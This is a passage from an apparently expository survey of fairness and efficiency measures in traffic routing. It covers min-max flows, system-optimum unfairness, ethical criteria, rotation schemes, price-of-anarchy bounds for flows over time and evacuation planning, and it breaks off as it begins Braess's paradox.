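The average journey time in a min-max flow is at most its longest journey time, which is at most the equilibrium travel time, which is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible average. If Pigou's long road takes one second more than an hour, the average nearly reaches this limit, because the only min-max flow puts everyone on the short road.

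The asterisk marks a best case. At least one min-max flow gives all drivers the same travel time, but others may not. In Pigou's example, every flow is a min-max flow, including the optimum, where half the drivers take twice as long as the rest.

To find a min-max flow in which all used routes take the same time, we can start with one that uses as few routes as possible, say u of them. With affine travel times, choosing the best flows for those routes is a linear programme. It minimises z subject to 2u inequalities, which require that no route takes longer than z and no flow is negative. This programme has a solution at a corner, where at least u of the inequalities hold with equality. No flow can be zero there, because u is the smallest possible number of routes. The equalities must therefore be the travel-time ones, so all u routes take exactly z.

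Unlike an equilibrium, such a flow can leave a faster route empty. Suppose two copies of Pigou's roads are placed end to end, and half the drivers take the short road first and the long road second, while the other half do the reverse. Everyone takes an hour and a half, but a driver who took both short roads would need only an hour.

When travel-time functions are curved, minimizing the longest journey time can make journey times very unequal. The quadratic network shows that there may be no min-max flow in which all journey times are equal. Correa and colleagues give examples with polynomials of degree p in which the unfairness of the only min-max flow approaches 2ᵖ, or 16 for the usual fourth power, and they know of no upper limit on this unfairness.

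### Why the optimum sends some drivers the long way

A system optimum equalises marginal costs rather than travel times. On a road that congests easily, the marginal cost is much higher than the travel time, so the planner keeps that road fast and lets drivers on a road that congests less easily take longer.

The same comparison limits how unequal the optimum can be. Let L be the marginal cost that all used routes between two points share.

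1. A link with travel time a + bx has marginal cost a + 2bx, which is at least its travel time and at most twice its travel time.
2. Adding up the links, a used route with travel time c has c ≤ L ≤ 2c.
3. Every used route therefore takes between L/2 and L, so no driver takes more than twice as long as another with the same trip.

For polynomials of degree p with no negative coefficients, the marginal cost is at most p + 1 times the travel time, so the unfairness is at most p + 1. This holds for any number of origin–destination pairs. (It does require x·t(x) to be convex, a condition that Correa and colleagues left out of their theorem.)

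With the Bureau of Public Roads formula the limit is 5, but the ratio gets close to that only when traffic is far above capacity. At capacity, a road that takes 11.5 minutes has a marginal cost of 17.5 minutes, which is 1.52 times as high. If no road exceeds its capacity at the optimum, nobody takes more than 52% longer than another driver making the same trip. If some roads carry twice their capacity, the limit rises to 3.8 times the other driver's time.

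With affine travel times and a single origin-destination pair, the longest journey at the system optimum takes at most twice as long as the shortest. The shortest takes no longer than the optimum's average, which is the lowest of any flow, and the longest journey in any flow takes at least as long as that flow's average. The longest journey at the optimum is therefore at most twice as long as the longest journey in any other flow.

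In *How Unfair is Optimal Routing?*, Roughgarden gives an example that can be made to come arbitrarily close to this bound. Suppose Pigou's long road takes 1.98 hours instead of one. At equilibrium everyone takes the short road and travels for an hour. The optimum sends 1% of drivers by the long road, adding 59 minutes to their journeys. The other 99% save 36 seconds each. The average journey is about a third of a second shorter.

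Roughgarden calls these drivers "martyrs". He also proves that, with one origin and destination and travel-time functions that are polynomials of degree p, no driver at the optimum travels for more than p + 1 times the equilibrium travel time.

### Other comparisons a driver might make

Jahn, Möhring and colleagues (2002), in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*, distinguish four kinds of unfairness, which differ in what they compare:

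- Loaded unfairness compares a driver's travel time with that of the fastest driver making the same trip. This is the ratio defined above.
- User-equilibrium unfairness compares it with the time the trip takes at equilibrium.
- Free-flow unfairness compares it with the fastest time on empty roads.
- Normal unfairness compares a route with the shortest alternative by a fixed yardstick, such as distance, that does not depend on the current traffic.

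These measures can disagree. Pigou's optimum has a loaded unfairness of 2, but its user-equilibrium unfairness is 1, because the drivers on the long road take an hour in both flows. In a model of Neukölln, a district of Berlin, 99% of drivers took at most 3.8 times their empty-road time at equilibrium and 2.3 times at the system optimum, so the optimum is fairer by that measure. Morandi uses a version of this free-flow comparison as a main measure of unfairness, but it seems to measure congestion more than fairness, since it rises even if everyone is delayed equally.

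Jahn and colleagues argue that drivers rarely know what their travel time would be at equilibrium and care more about other drivers' current travel times. That is plausible once a routing system has been running for years, but when a city first introduces one, commuters will surely compare their new journeys with their old ones.

### Counting every minute equally

The usual case for minimising total travel time is utilitarian, because it counts a minute the same whoever spends it. Most appraisals of transport projects rest on some version of this view. The economist John Harsanyi supported it with a thought experiment in which people choose between arrangements without knowing which person they will be. If they have an equal chance of being anyone, they should want the arrangement with the best average outcome.

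Harsanyi's argument is more persuasive if the chances are equal. In Roughgarden's example, a navigation service might pick the unlucky 1% at random each morning. A driver could reasonably agree to that in advance, although a third of a second a day is a small gain for the risk of losing an hour. If the service picked the same people every day, those people would not have that reason to agree.

Adding up minutes also treats 59 extra minutes for one driver as no worse than 36 extra seconds for each of 98 others. That is hard to accept if the one driver loses a job by arriving late and the others don't notice the delay. A planner could give long delays more weight per minute, but would then no longer minimise total travel time.

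### Protecting the worst-off

People who argue for minimising the longest journey usually appeal to the philosopher John Rawls. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) summarises his difference principle as saying, roughly, that a fair distribution of resources makes the worst-off as well off as possible. Optimisation researchers call the corresponding rule maximin. Applied to travel times, maximin favours a min-max flow.

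The maximin rule considers only the worst-off, so it ranks the equilibrium and the optimum equally on Pigou's roads. The survey *Operational Research* (2023) notes that maximin can also overlook disadvantaged people who are not the very worst-off. One repair is a lexicographic rule, which compares outcomes for the worst-off first, then breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off, and so on.

The lexicographic rule is only a partial repair. Suppose 1,000 drivers use Pigou's roads. The rule ranks the optimum, where 500 drivers take an hour, above the equilibrium, where all 1,000 do. But it ranks highest a flow that sends one driver by the long road, because only that driver then takes an hour. This flow saves the other 999 drivers 3.6 seconds each, while the optimum saves an average of 15 minutes per driver.

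The driver with the longest journey is also probably not the worst-off person in any sense Rawls meant, and may be a wealthy commuter who chose a house in the country. Pereira, Schwanen and Banister, in *Distributive justice and equity in transportation*, review utilitarian, libertarian, Rawlsian and other theories. They combine Rawls with the "capability" approach, which asks what people are actually able to do, and conclude that transport policy should focus on accessibility, meaning people's ability to reach the places they need. *A justice-theoretic approach to the distribution of transportation benefits* (2012) also focuses on access, but follows the philosopher Michael Walzer in arguing that society should distribute access separately from goods that people buy in a market. Neither position directly supports a min-max flow, which counts only driving time and so leaves out people who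 cannot afford a car.

*Designing Equitable Transit Networks* (2022) compared a utilitarian objective with a Rawlsian one for public transport in Chattanooga, Tennessee. With a small budget, the Rawlsian plan could especially help the groups that needed transit most, sometimes at the expense of others. With a large budget, prioritizing those groups made no difference, because the network could serve everyone efficiently.

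These objections are weaker in an evacuation. If everyone has to be out within two hours, it matters little whether most people get out in 40 minutes or 60.

### Equal times and envy

At equilibrium, drivers making the same trip take the same time. Part of the case for equal times is that people resent unequal ones. Morandi argues that drivers would not follow instructions from a system that ignored fairness, which would defeat the purpose of calculating an optimum. Riehl, Kouvelas and Makridis (2024), in *Towards Fair Roads*, add that fairness encourages people to obey traffic rules and reduces public resistance to new ones.

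Some evidence comes from ramp meters, the traffic lights that control how quickly vehicles enter a motorway. *C-EQ-ALINEA* (Riehl, Alami Badissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that very uneven waits at different ramps have led drivers to run the lights and campaign to have them switched off. In several cases politicians stepped in even though the meters reduced delay overall. But a long wait at a red light is easy to see, and drivers may be less aware that a navigation app has sent them by a slower route.

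Equality can leave everyone worse off, a problem philosophers call the levelling-down objection. In the quadratic network, every driver takes two hours at equilibrium, although traffic could be routed so that nobody takes more than 1.6. Equality alone does not require drivers to choose sensibly. If Pigou's long road took two hours and everyone used it, unfairness would still be 1.

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Replacing the equilibrium with the min-max flow in the quadratic network is one, and so is replacing the equilibrium with the optimum on Pigou's roads. On Wardrop's two routes, the optimum helps 586 drivers and harms 414, so the Pareto criterion does not rank the two flows. The criterion avoids weighing one driver's time against another's, but it often leaves flows unranked.

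*Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy* notes that equilibrium and optimum are usually incomparable in this way. It also mistakenly states that the best equilibrium is Pareto-optimal on any single day. The quadratic network has only one equilibrium, and the min-max flow gets every driver to their destination sooner on the same day.

Real roads may pose fewer dilemmas than these examples. Riehl and colleagues simulated ramp meters on Amsterdam's 32-kilometre ring road and judged them by several ethical criteria. They used average delay for Harsanyi's criterion, maximum delay for Rawls's, and the Gini coefficient for the egalitarian one. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all delays are equal and rises with inequality. Compared with no metering, their own controller, which lets neighbouring ramps share information, cut the average delay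 across ramps by 56%, the delay at the worst ramp by 53% and the Gini coefficient by 28%. However, about 9% fewer vehicles set off in the simulation with this controller, so its delay figures cover fewer drivers.

The choice between two older controllers did depend on the measure. ALINEA, which runs each ramp separately, had the lower average delay across ramps, 179 seconds against 186 for the coordinated METALINE. METALINE had the lower delay at the worst ramp, 325 seconds against 330, and the lower Gini coefficient. It also had the lower average delay per vehicle, 168 seconds against 180, so even the ranking by average delay depends on whether one averages over ramps or vehicles.

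### Taking turns on the slow route

Commuters repeat their trips, so a planner could keep the optimal flow every day and rotate drivers between the routes. On Wardrop's two routes, each driver would take the slow route on about 41% of days. Over a few months, everyone's average journey would be 28.3 minutes, compared with 30 at equilibrium, so the optimum would give drivers equal average times as well as the lowest total.

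*Wardropian Cycles* proves that drivers can always rotate among routes so that all of them use each route equally often. If Q drivers are arranged in a circle and each day every driver takes the route that the next driver took the day before, then after Q days each driver has used every route as many times as there are drivers on it each day.

A shorter rotation often works. In one of the study's examples, 18 drivers are split among three routes. Four drivers take 15 minutes, six take 14 and eight take 9, for an average of 12. The simple rotation lasts 18 days. But a driver who alternates between 15 and 9 minutes also averages 12, so eight of the drivers can complete their rotation in two days, and the other ten can complete theirs in five.

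For trips in Barcelona, the median rotation lasted 11 days, but 5% took more than 90 days and the longest took 777. A simpler rule works faster by assigning the quickest routes each day to the drivers who have lost the most time so far. It may never equalise the averages exactly, but in Barcelona it had removed 93% of the initial inequity after ten days, measured by drivers' squared deviations from the average.

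Rotation evens out travel times only among drivers with the same origin and destination. In Barcelona, the average journey was longer at the optimum than at equilibrium for 17.5% of origin–destination pairs, so rotation would still leave drivers in those pairs with longer journeys on average. The study proposes requiring that no pair's average journey be longer than at equilibrium, but does not solve the resulting optimisation problem.

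Drivers also need a reason to wait their turn. The study argues that nobody wants to leave the rota because a return to equilibrium would make their journeys longer, but one driver leaving would not bring the equilibrium back. On Wardrop's routes, that driver could take Route 1 every day and travel for 24.1 minutes while everyone else kept to the rota. The study suggests that the operator could detect and expel such drivers, but calls this optional. It seems necessary, though expulsion would achieve little if an expelled driver could still use the fast road.

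Turn-taking also changes the benchmark from the time a single journey takes to the average over weeks. That suits most commuting, but it is less suitable for someone who must be on time on a particular day, or for people fleeing a flood, who will not get another turn. For most trips, the difference between routes is small anyway. In Barcelona, the slowest and fastest routes at the optimum differed by less than a minute for 80% of origin-destination pairs, and by just under ten minutes at most.

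### Least total time with a limit on unfairness

A planner can also give up part of the time saving to protect drivers from very long routes. The survey *Operational Research* describes general formulas for this trade-off. One has a parameter α and gives the utilitarian criterion at α = 0, approaching maximin as α grows without limit. Another gives priority to the worst-off until doing so would sacrifice too much efficiency. Traffic researchers have more often minimised total time subject to a limit on unfairness.

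Jahn and colleagues developed the best-known version, the constrained system optimum. It allows only routes whose "normal length" is at most, say, 2% greater than that of the shortest route for the same trip, and finds the flow on those routes with the lowest total travel time. The normal length must be fixed in advance because the calculation becomes much harder if the permitted routes change with the traffic.

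The first idea was to measure a route's normal length by its travel time on empty roads. In Neukölln, with any tolerance below 40%, this made total travel time higher than at equilibrium, because drivers had too few routes to choose from. Using equilibrium travel times solves the problem. Every route that drivers use at equilibrium then has the shortest normal length for its trip, so the equilibrium always satisfies the limit, and the best permitted flow cannot have a higher total.

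The table gives their results with a 2% tolerance. The unfairness figures are 99th percentiles, so 1% of drivers fared worse.

| Network | Total time, equilibrium | Total time, 2% limit | Total time, optimum | Share of possible saving | Unfairness, 2% limit | Unfairness, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neukölln | 2,903 | 2,732 | 2,653 | 68% | 1.304 | 1.555 |
| Friedrichshain (Berlin) | 682 | 621 | 591 | 67% | 1.652 | 2.063 |
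| Sioux Falls | 7,448 | 7,256 | 7,199 | 77% | 1.258 | 1.295 |
| All of Berlin | 16,223 | 15,806 | 15,544 | 61% | 1.214 | 1.438 |

In Neukölln, the limit kept about two-thirds of the possible saving and removed almost half of the excess unfairness. With the limit, 4.5% of drivers took over 10% longer than the fastest driver with the same trip, compared with 15.3% at the optimum. Around 80% had shorter journeys than at equilibrium, and 0.3% had journeys at least 10% longer. In Sioux Falls, the limit barely reduced unfairness.

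A 2% limit still left some drivers in Neukölln taking 30% longer than others. The limit applies to travel times at equilibrium, not to the times drivers experience after the planner reroutes traffic. Two routes that take equally long at equilibrium can have very different travel times once the planner has moved traffic from one to the other.

The method is practical for a large city. Finding the fastest route subject to a length limit is NP-hard in general, but a desktop computer of the time solved the Berlin case, with nearly 50,000 origin–destination pairs, in 21 minutes. *Efficiency and Fairness of System-Optimal Routing with User Constraints* (Schulz, 2006) later provided theoretical guarantees of the approach's efficiency and fairness. All of these results assume that every driver follows the recommended route.

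### Limiting average unfairness instead

In *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*, Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026) object that one unlucky driver can determine the value of a worst-case measure. They propose dividing the average travel time for a trip by the shortest, instead of dividing the longest by the shortest. At the optimum on Pigou's roads, their ratio is 45/30, or 1.5, while the worst-case ratio is 2.

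The difference can matter a great deal to a planner. Suppose Pigou's long road takes 72 minutes and the planner sets a limit of 1.2.

- If the limit applies to the longest journey, nobody can use the long road. As soon as anyone did, the short road would take less than an hour, and 72 minutes would be more than 1.2 times as long. Everyone travels for 60 minutes.
- If the limit applies to the average, 29% of drivers can take the long road. The short road then takes 42.6 minutes and the average is 51.1, close to the unrestricted minimum of 50.4.

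Su and colleagues prove that, for the same numerical limit, restricting the average never leads to a higher total travel time than restricting the longest journey. On parallel roads the total is lower, unless the limit on the longest journey already permits the optimum. They also tested both limits on models of Anaheim, Sioux Falls, eastern Massachusetts and Friedrichshain. The limit on the average gave a lower total at every level they tried, with one exception in Friedrichshain.

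These results are less impressive than they look, because a limit of 1.2 on the average is looser than the same limit on the worst case. The average journey is never longer than the longest one, so any flow that satisfies the worst-case limit also satisfies the average one. A planner who wanted a lower total travel time could instead raise the worst-case limit, and the comparison does not show which change would be fairer to drivers. The tests also measured both kinds of unfairness on the same series of flows between equilibrium and optimum, which made an advantage for the looser limit very likely.

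The average measure is also high when a few drivers travel much faster than the rest and low when a few travel much slower. In Roughgarden's example, where 1% of drivers travel for twice as long as everyone else, average unfairness is only 1.01. With ten units of traffic on Pigou's original roads, 95% of drivers take an hour at the optimum and 5% take half an hour, so average unfairness is 1.95. As traffic grows, it approaches 2, which is why the worst-case bound of p + 1 is the same for both measures. Limiting the longest journey, or at least the 99th percentile, would better address the objection that the system optimum sacrifices a few drivers.

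## Using flow as the benchmark: road load, throughput and clearance time

Engineers often rate a road by how many vehicles it carries. In the static model, a network's throughput is the same at the user equilibrium and the system optimum. If 1,000 drivers set off every hour and none cancels the trip, 1,000 arrive every hour, however they divide among the routes. On Wardrop's two routes, the equilibrium, the optimum and the even split all have the same throughput.

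Ranking these assignments by flow requires a more precise definition of "flow". One candidate is capacity, which Wardrop defined as the flow at which average journey speed falls to the lowest acceptable level. When that level was set at 15 miles per hour, a 30-foot street in central London had a capacity of about 700 vehicles an hour, and a 50-foot street about 1,700.

The same idea applies to a network. Suppose the average journey on Wardrop's two routes may take no more than 30 minutes. Drivers who choose their own routes reach that limit at 1,000 vehicles an hour, while a planner could accommodate about 1,054. But if the limit applies to every journey, the planner can't exceed 1,000 either, because on parallel routes the equilibrium already keeps the longest journey as short as possible.

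### Vehicles on the road

Wardrop also pointed out a link between journey times and the number of vehicles on the road. In steady traffic, the number of vehicles on a route at any moment is the flow multiplied by the travel time. If 600 vehicles an hour take a route and each spends half an hour on it, the route holds 300 vehicles. (Queueing theorists now call this Little's law.) Adding up the routes gives

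vehicles en route = total flow × average journey time

When total flow is fixed, the assignment with the lowest average journey time therefore has the fewest vehicles on the road. Wardrop noted that the same holds for a whole network.

When 1,000 vehicles an hour use the two routes, at equilibrium there are 333 vehicles on Route 1 and 167 on Route 2 at any moment, or 500 in all. At the optimum there are about 236 on each, or 471 in all. The even split also gives 500, with 167 on Route 1 and 333 on Route 2.

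The number of vehicles en route is therefore the same benchmark as total travel time, in different units, since 30,000 vehicle-minutes of travel in every hour means 500 vehicles on the road at once. It could be easier to measure, though, because an engineer could count the vehicles in a few aerial photographs and divide the average count by the hourly flow to get the average journey time, without following any vehicle from start to finish.

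### Adding up the load on every link

A link's utilisation is its flow divided by its capacity, and the total load is the sum of utilisation over all links. Total load can rank flows in the opposite order from a count of vehicles, though the two measures sound similar.

*Modeling Network Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles* gives a small example in which drivers travel between two places by a direct link or a two-link detour. Every link follows the Bureau of Public Roads formula, with a capacity of 20 and a travel time of 1 when empty. Demand can be anywhere between 30 and 50, and the highest load occurs at 50 in both the equilibrium and the optimum.

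- At equilibrium, 33.2 units take the direct link and 16.8 take the detour. The load is 33.2/20 + 2 × 16.8/20 = 3.34.
- At the system optimum, 28.4 units take the direct link and 21.6 take the detour. The load is 28.4/20 + 2 × 21.6/20 = 3.58.

The ratio is 0.93, so by this benchmark selfish drivers do better than the planner. This is because the planner sends more of them on the detour, where each driver uses two links instead of one and adds twice as much to the total load, even if both links are nearly empty.

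We can compare these two flows with two others in the same network.

| | Direct / detour | Total load | Highest utilisation | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the direct link | 50 / 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 343 |
| User equilibrium | 33.2 / 16.8 | 3.34 | 1.66 | 107 |
| System optimum | 28.4 / 21.6 | 3.58 | 1.42 | 98 |
| Even split | 25 / 25 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 102 |

The equilibrium isn't the best flow in any of the last three columns. The lowest possible load is 2.50, so the price of anarchy for total load is 3.34/2.50, or 1.34, rather than 0.93.

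To reach that lowest load, everyone would have to take the direct link, and total travel time would more than triple. Total load is a poor measure of congestion because it doesn't reflect how slowly traffic moves. When all links have the same length and capacity, as they might here, total load is proportional to the distance driven and might be a rough guide to fuel use or road wear.

The 0.93 figure also comes from a network chosen as an illustration. In the study's tests on larger networks, including Sioux Falls, congestion at equilibrium was typically close to congestion at the optimum.

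### The worst link

A planner may care less about the total than about the link with the highest utilisation, where a small accident could stop traffic. In the table, the even split has the lowest maximum utilisation and the optimum has the second lowest.

Researchers often define the worst link by travel time instead. In *On the Hardness of Network Design for Bottleneck Routing Games*, Fotakis, Kaporis and colleagues define the bottleneck cost of a route as the travel time on its slowest link. The bottleneck cost of a flow is the travel time on the slowest link in use, and the bottleneck objective is to minimize it.

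Minimising the bottleneck can greatly increase total travel time. Suppose a direct link takes 10 minutes, and a detour consists of 20 links that take 9 minutes each. The detour has the lower bottleneck cost, so the planner sends everybody that way, and a 10-minute trip takes three hours. The planner would still choose the detour however many 9-minute links were added to it, so the trip can become arbitrarily long.

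Minimising total travel time can be just as bad for the bottleneck. Suppose the direct link takes 60 minutes and the detour consists of 60 links that take 61 seconds each. The direct link is a minute faster, so everybody takes it, and the bottleneck cost is 60 minutes, compared with about one minute on the detour. The ratio between these two costs also grows without limit as the detour is divided into more and shorter links.

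Neither example involves congestion, which suggests a problem with the measure. If an engineer marked a junction halfway along the 60-minute road, the road's bottleneck cost would halve, though nobody's journey would change. The bottleneck objective makes more sense when the ends of a link have practical significance. *Selfish Routing on Dynamic Flows* (Antonsen, 2015) gives the example of transporting livestock between stops where handlers feed and inspect the animals. There the longest stretch between stops may matter more than the length of the whole trip.

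Utilisation seems a safer choice for roads, because an extra junction on the map doesn't change a road's capacity, but using it as the benchmark can still produce absurd detours. If two roads have the same capacity, an even split minimises the highest utilisation, even if one road takes ten minutes and the other ten hours.

In the model of Fotakis and colleagues, drivers care only about the slowest link on their route. This can lead to very different equilibria in the same network. For example, suppose one unit of traffic can reach its destination through junction U or junction V, and a link also runs from U to V. The travel time on each link equals its flow. If everyone goes from the origin to U, then to V, then to the destination, each driver's slowest link takes 1. Each of the other two routes includes one of these links, so nobody gains by switching. If half the drivers went through U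 and half through V, no link would take more than 1/2.

The price of anarchy for the bottleneck is therefore 2 in this network, and in larger ones it can grow in proportion to the number of junctions. Drivers who minimised their whole journey time would not stay in this equilibrium, because the route through both junctions takes 3 and a driver could switch to one that takes 1. At least one equilibrium always has the lowest possible bottleneck cost, but nothing in the model makes drivers settle on it.

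### Following traffic through time

Throughput becomes a useful benchmark once a model tracks vehicles through the network, because drivers in such a model can queue at one road while another is empty.

In *Nash Equilibria and the Price of Anarchy for Flows Over Time*, Koch and Skutella use a queueing model that goes back to the economist William Vickrey. Each link has a fixed travel time and a capacity, which here is an absolute limit on how many vehicles can leave the link per minute. If vehicles arrive faster than this limit, they queue and leave in the order they arrived. With 100 vehicles in the queue and a capacity of 20 a minute, the next driver waits five minutes.

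Drivers leave the origin at a steady rate, and each takes the route that will get them to the destination earliest, given the queues they will meet on the way. At equilibrium nobody overtakes anyone, because a driver who would be overtaken could have taken the faster route instead. Cominetti, Correa and Larré (2014), in *Dynamic Equilibria in Fluid Queueing Networks*, proved that such an equilibrium exists and is unique within a natural class of flows.

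Bhaskar, Fleischer and Anshelevich (2010), in *A Stackelberg Strategy for Routing Flow over Time*, distinguish three measures, each with its own price of anarchy:

- **Arrivals by a deadline** is the number of vehicles that have reached the destination by a given time. More is better, so here the usual ratio is inverted, and the price of anarchy is the highest possible number divided by the number at equilibrium.
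- **Total delay** is the sum of all arrival times, counted from when the first driver sets off.
- **Clearance time** is the time at which the last vehicle arrives.

With one origin and one destination, a planner who could control every driver could use a single plan that is best by all three measures. David Gale proved in 1959 that there is always a flow, now called an earliest arrival flow, that maximizes the number of vehicles that have arrived by every moment. The equilibrium, however, can do well by one measure and badly by another.

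### An equilibrium that takes four hours instead of three

Correa, Cristi and Oosterwijk (2019), in *On the Price of Anarchy for flows over time*, give an example that is small enough to follow by hand. Here 2,000 drivers set off over two hours, at 1,000 an hour. The roads are:

- Origin to U: no travel time, capacity 500 an hour
- Origin to V: one hour, capacity 1,000 an hour
- U to V: no travel time, capacity 1,000 an hour
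- U to destination: one hour, capacity 1,000 an hour
- V to destination: no travel time, capacity 500 an hour

At equilibrium, everyone in the first hour goes through U and then V, since the only delay on that route is the queue. By the end of that hour, the wait for the road to U is an hour long, and half of the drivers start going straight to V. But everyone still has to take the road from V to the destination, which lets through only 500 drivers an hour, so the last driver arrives after four hours.

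In an earliest arrival flow, half of the drivers in the first hour go through U and V and arrive immediately, while the other half go straight to V. In the second hour, the drivers who reach U take the one-hour road to the destination. Both roads into the destination are busy during the third hour, and everyone has arrived by the end of it.

| Hours since the first departure | Arrived, equilibrium | Arrived, earliest arrival flow |
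|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The price of anarchy for clearance time is 4/3. For arrivals by a deadline, it is also 4/3 if the deadline is three hours, but 1 for any deadline up to two hours. Total delay is 4,000 hours at equilibrium and 3,500 in the earliest arrival flow, a ratio of 1.14. This ratio is lower partly because every driver's delay is measured from when the first driver leaves. Measured from each driver's own departure, the average journey takes 60 minutes at equilibrium and 45 in the earliest arrival flow, a ratio of 4/3.

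A planner who looked only at clearance time could choose a plan that is worse than the equilibrium in other ways. Correa and colleagues describe a simpler plan that always sends half the drivers through U alone and half through V alone. It also finishes in three hours, and total delay is 4,000 hours, the same as at equilibrium, but nobody arrives in the first hour, when 500 drivers would have arrived at equilibrium.

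### Missing a deadline by three minutes

The gap between the measures can be far larger. The next example uses a type of network from the same paper, with capacities chosen here to make the contrast clear.

A main road starts with a capacity of 640 vehicles a minute. Its capacity halves at each of six junctions, so the last stretch can carry only 10 a minute. At each junction, a side road with the other half of the capacity leads to the destination. The main road takes no time to drive apart from queues, and the side roads take 63, 62, 60, 56, 48 and 32 minutes, in that order. In three minutes, 1,920 drivers set off.

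Every driver who leaves in the first minute stays on the main road, because even a long queue there is no slower than a side road. These 640 drivers reach the destination at 10 a minute, and the last of them arrives in minute 64. By then the queues are long enough to make the side roads worthwhile for the remaining 1,280 drivers, who spread out over all the roads and arrive within two more minutes.

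A planner would use the side roads from the start and could get all 1,920 drivers to the destination in 63 minutes. At equilibrium, only 630 have arrived by then, and the last driver arrives after 66 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore about 3 for arrivals by minute 63, but only 66/63, or 1.05, for clearance time.

If the road halved at more junctions in the same pattern, each extra halving would add about 1/2 to the first ratio and bring the second closer to 1. So an equilibrium can be almost optimal when judged by clearance time and arbitrarily bad when judged by the number of people who meet a deadline.

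### How large the loss can be

Koch and Skutella proved that if every route takes the same time when there are no queues, the equilibrium is an earliest arrival flow and is therefore optimal by all three measures. This covers networks where driving time is negligible and all the delay comes from queues. They also proved that if these route times can differ, the price of anarchy for arrivals by a deadline has no upper limit. In their worst examples, it grows in proportion to the number of links.

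The worst cases do not arise in simple networks. *Bicriteria Nash Flows over Time* (2021) models drivers who seek the cheapest route that meets a deadline. On parallel routes, a planner could get at most twice as many drivers to their destination on time as would arrive on time at equilibrium.

The results for clearance time are much more reassuring. Bhaskar and colleagues proved that the equilibrium takes at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times as long as the quickest plan. Their theorem assumes that the quickest plan uses the full capacity of every link and lets drivers in at the same rate as the equilibrium. A planner can arrange this by cutting each link's capacity to what the quickest plan needs, and the bound still holds against the quickest plan for the original network.

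The same condition limits total delay to 2e/(e − 1), or about 3.16, times the minimum. If the quickest plan takes T, everyone at equilibrium arrives by 1.58T, while the average arrival time in any plan is at least T/2. Dividing 1.58T by T/2 gives the bound. The argument is fairly crude, and the true worst case may be lower.

Correa and colleagues need a weaker condition for clearance time. They do not change the roads, and require only that drivers enter at the rate the quickest plan would use at the start. This is easier to arrange, since ramp meters already do something similar. Correa and colleagues also show that the bound of e/(e − 1) is tight, using a main road that narrows gradually at many junctions, by a total factor of about e.

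Their proof shows where the number comes from:

1. The equilibrium takes longer than the quickest plan by at most the number of vehicles in queues when the last driver comes through, divided by the rate at which drivers set off.
2. Suppose drivers set off r times as fast as they arrive. Each minute's departures then take r minutes to arrive. On parallel routes, a fraction 1 − 1/r of each minute's departures adds to the queues, which is (1/r)(1 − 1/r) for each minute at the destination.
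3. That expression is largest at r = 2, where it is 1/4. The extra time is therefore at most a quarter of the equilibrium's clearance time, so the ratio is at most 4/3.
4. In other networks, drivers may queue at several places in turn, and the natural logarithm of r takes the place of 1 − 1/r. The largest value of (ln r)/r is 1/e, at r = e, and this gives e/(e − 1).

The 4/3 bound for parallel routes matches the static bound for affine travel times and comes from the same algebra. It holds whatever the rate at which drivers depart.

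For other networks, removing the condition on the entry rate depends on what Correa and colleagues call the monotonicity conjecture, which is that letting drivers in faster never delays the time by which a given number of them have arrived. This isn't obvious, because faster entry also changes which routes drivers take, and by early 2025 it had been proved only for fairly simple networks.

One of those is a chain of stages, each with several parallel roads. Schmand, Schürenberg and Strehler (2025), in *On the Price of Anarchy in Packet Routing Games with FIFO*, built such chains in which the number of fast roads falls by one at each stage. The slow roads are just slow enough that no driver takes them, so everyone queues for the fast ones. The ratio approaches e/(e − 1), which makes that the exact worst case for such chains, however fast drivers enter.

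Schmand and colleagues mainly study whole vehicles instead of a divisible fluid. For chains, they prove that the clearance time at equilibrium is at most twice the shortest possible time, T, provided that drivers also reach every junction as early as they can. These drivers all reach the first junction within T, and the rest of the trip takes each of them at most another T. The worst case for whole vehicles on these networks is therefore between 1.58 and 2 times T.

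The loss also fades in very long rushes. Correa and colleagues note that the ratio of clearance times approaches 1 as the number of vehicles grows, because traffic eventually settles into a steady pattern that uses the roads as well as a planner could. Traffic on the main road with six junctions reaches such a pattern after the first minute of departures.

### Evacuations

Evacuation planners have good reason to prefer these measures to travel time, because people are in danger until they get out, including while they wait to leave. Someone who waits at home for an hour and then drives for ten minutes is in danger for as long as someone who sits in traffic for 70 minutes.

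The choice among the three measures depends on the danger. If everybody must be out before a dam is opened at a known time, clearance time is enough. Total delay might be better for smoke or radiation, where harm builds up with every minute of exposure. But often nobody knows how much time there is, which is Antonsen's reason for counting how many people are out at every moment. In the example with six junctions, a planner who looked only at clearance time would see a difference of three minutes, but a flood that arrived after 63 minutes would catch 1,290 drivers.

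The longest individual journey is a separate measure, and these bounds do not apply to it. Bhaskar and colleagues cite a result that, in this queueing model, the longest journey at equilibrium can exceed the best possible by a factor that grows with the number of junctions.

I would be wary of using 1.58 as a safety margin in any case.

The theorem covers one origin and one destination, and assumes that drivers foresee every queue and that queues take up no road space. On a real evacuation route, a queue can stretch back through a junction and block drivers who are going somewhere else. Israel and Sering (2020) show in *The Impact of Spillback on the Price of Anarchy* that when queues spill back this way, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even if all links have the same capacity.

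Drivers who can't foresee the queues may also do worse. Graf and Harks (2020), in *The Price of Anarchy for Instantaneous Dynamic Equilibria*, study drivers who reconsider at every junction and take the quickest route given the current queues, as someone might with a navigation app. In the worst cases, the losses in clearance time and total travel time grow at least in proportion to the amount of traffic. An evacuation puts an unusual amount of traffic on the roads, and few of the drivers will have practice predicting where queues will form.

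## Braess's paradox: a new road that slows every driver

In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can slow every driver down, even though it gives them an extra choice and takes none away. According to *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020), Braess was 29 when a seminar by W. Knödel in Münster prompted the work, and he did not know of Wardrop's two criteria. His paper nevertheless contains versions of both.

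### Two routes and a short cut

The simplest version has four junctions: the origin, U, V and the destination. One unit of traffic makes the trip on these roads, where x is the fraction of drivers on a road:

- Origin to U: x hours
- U to destination: one hour
- Origin to V: one hour
- V to destination: x hours

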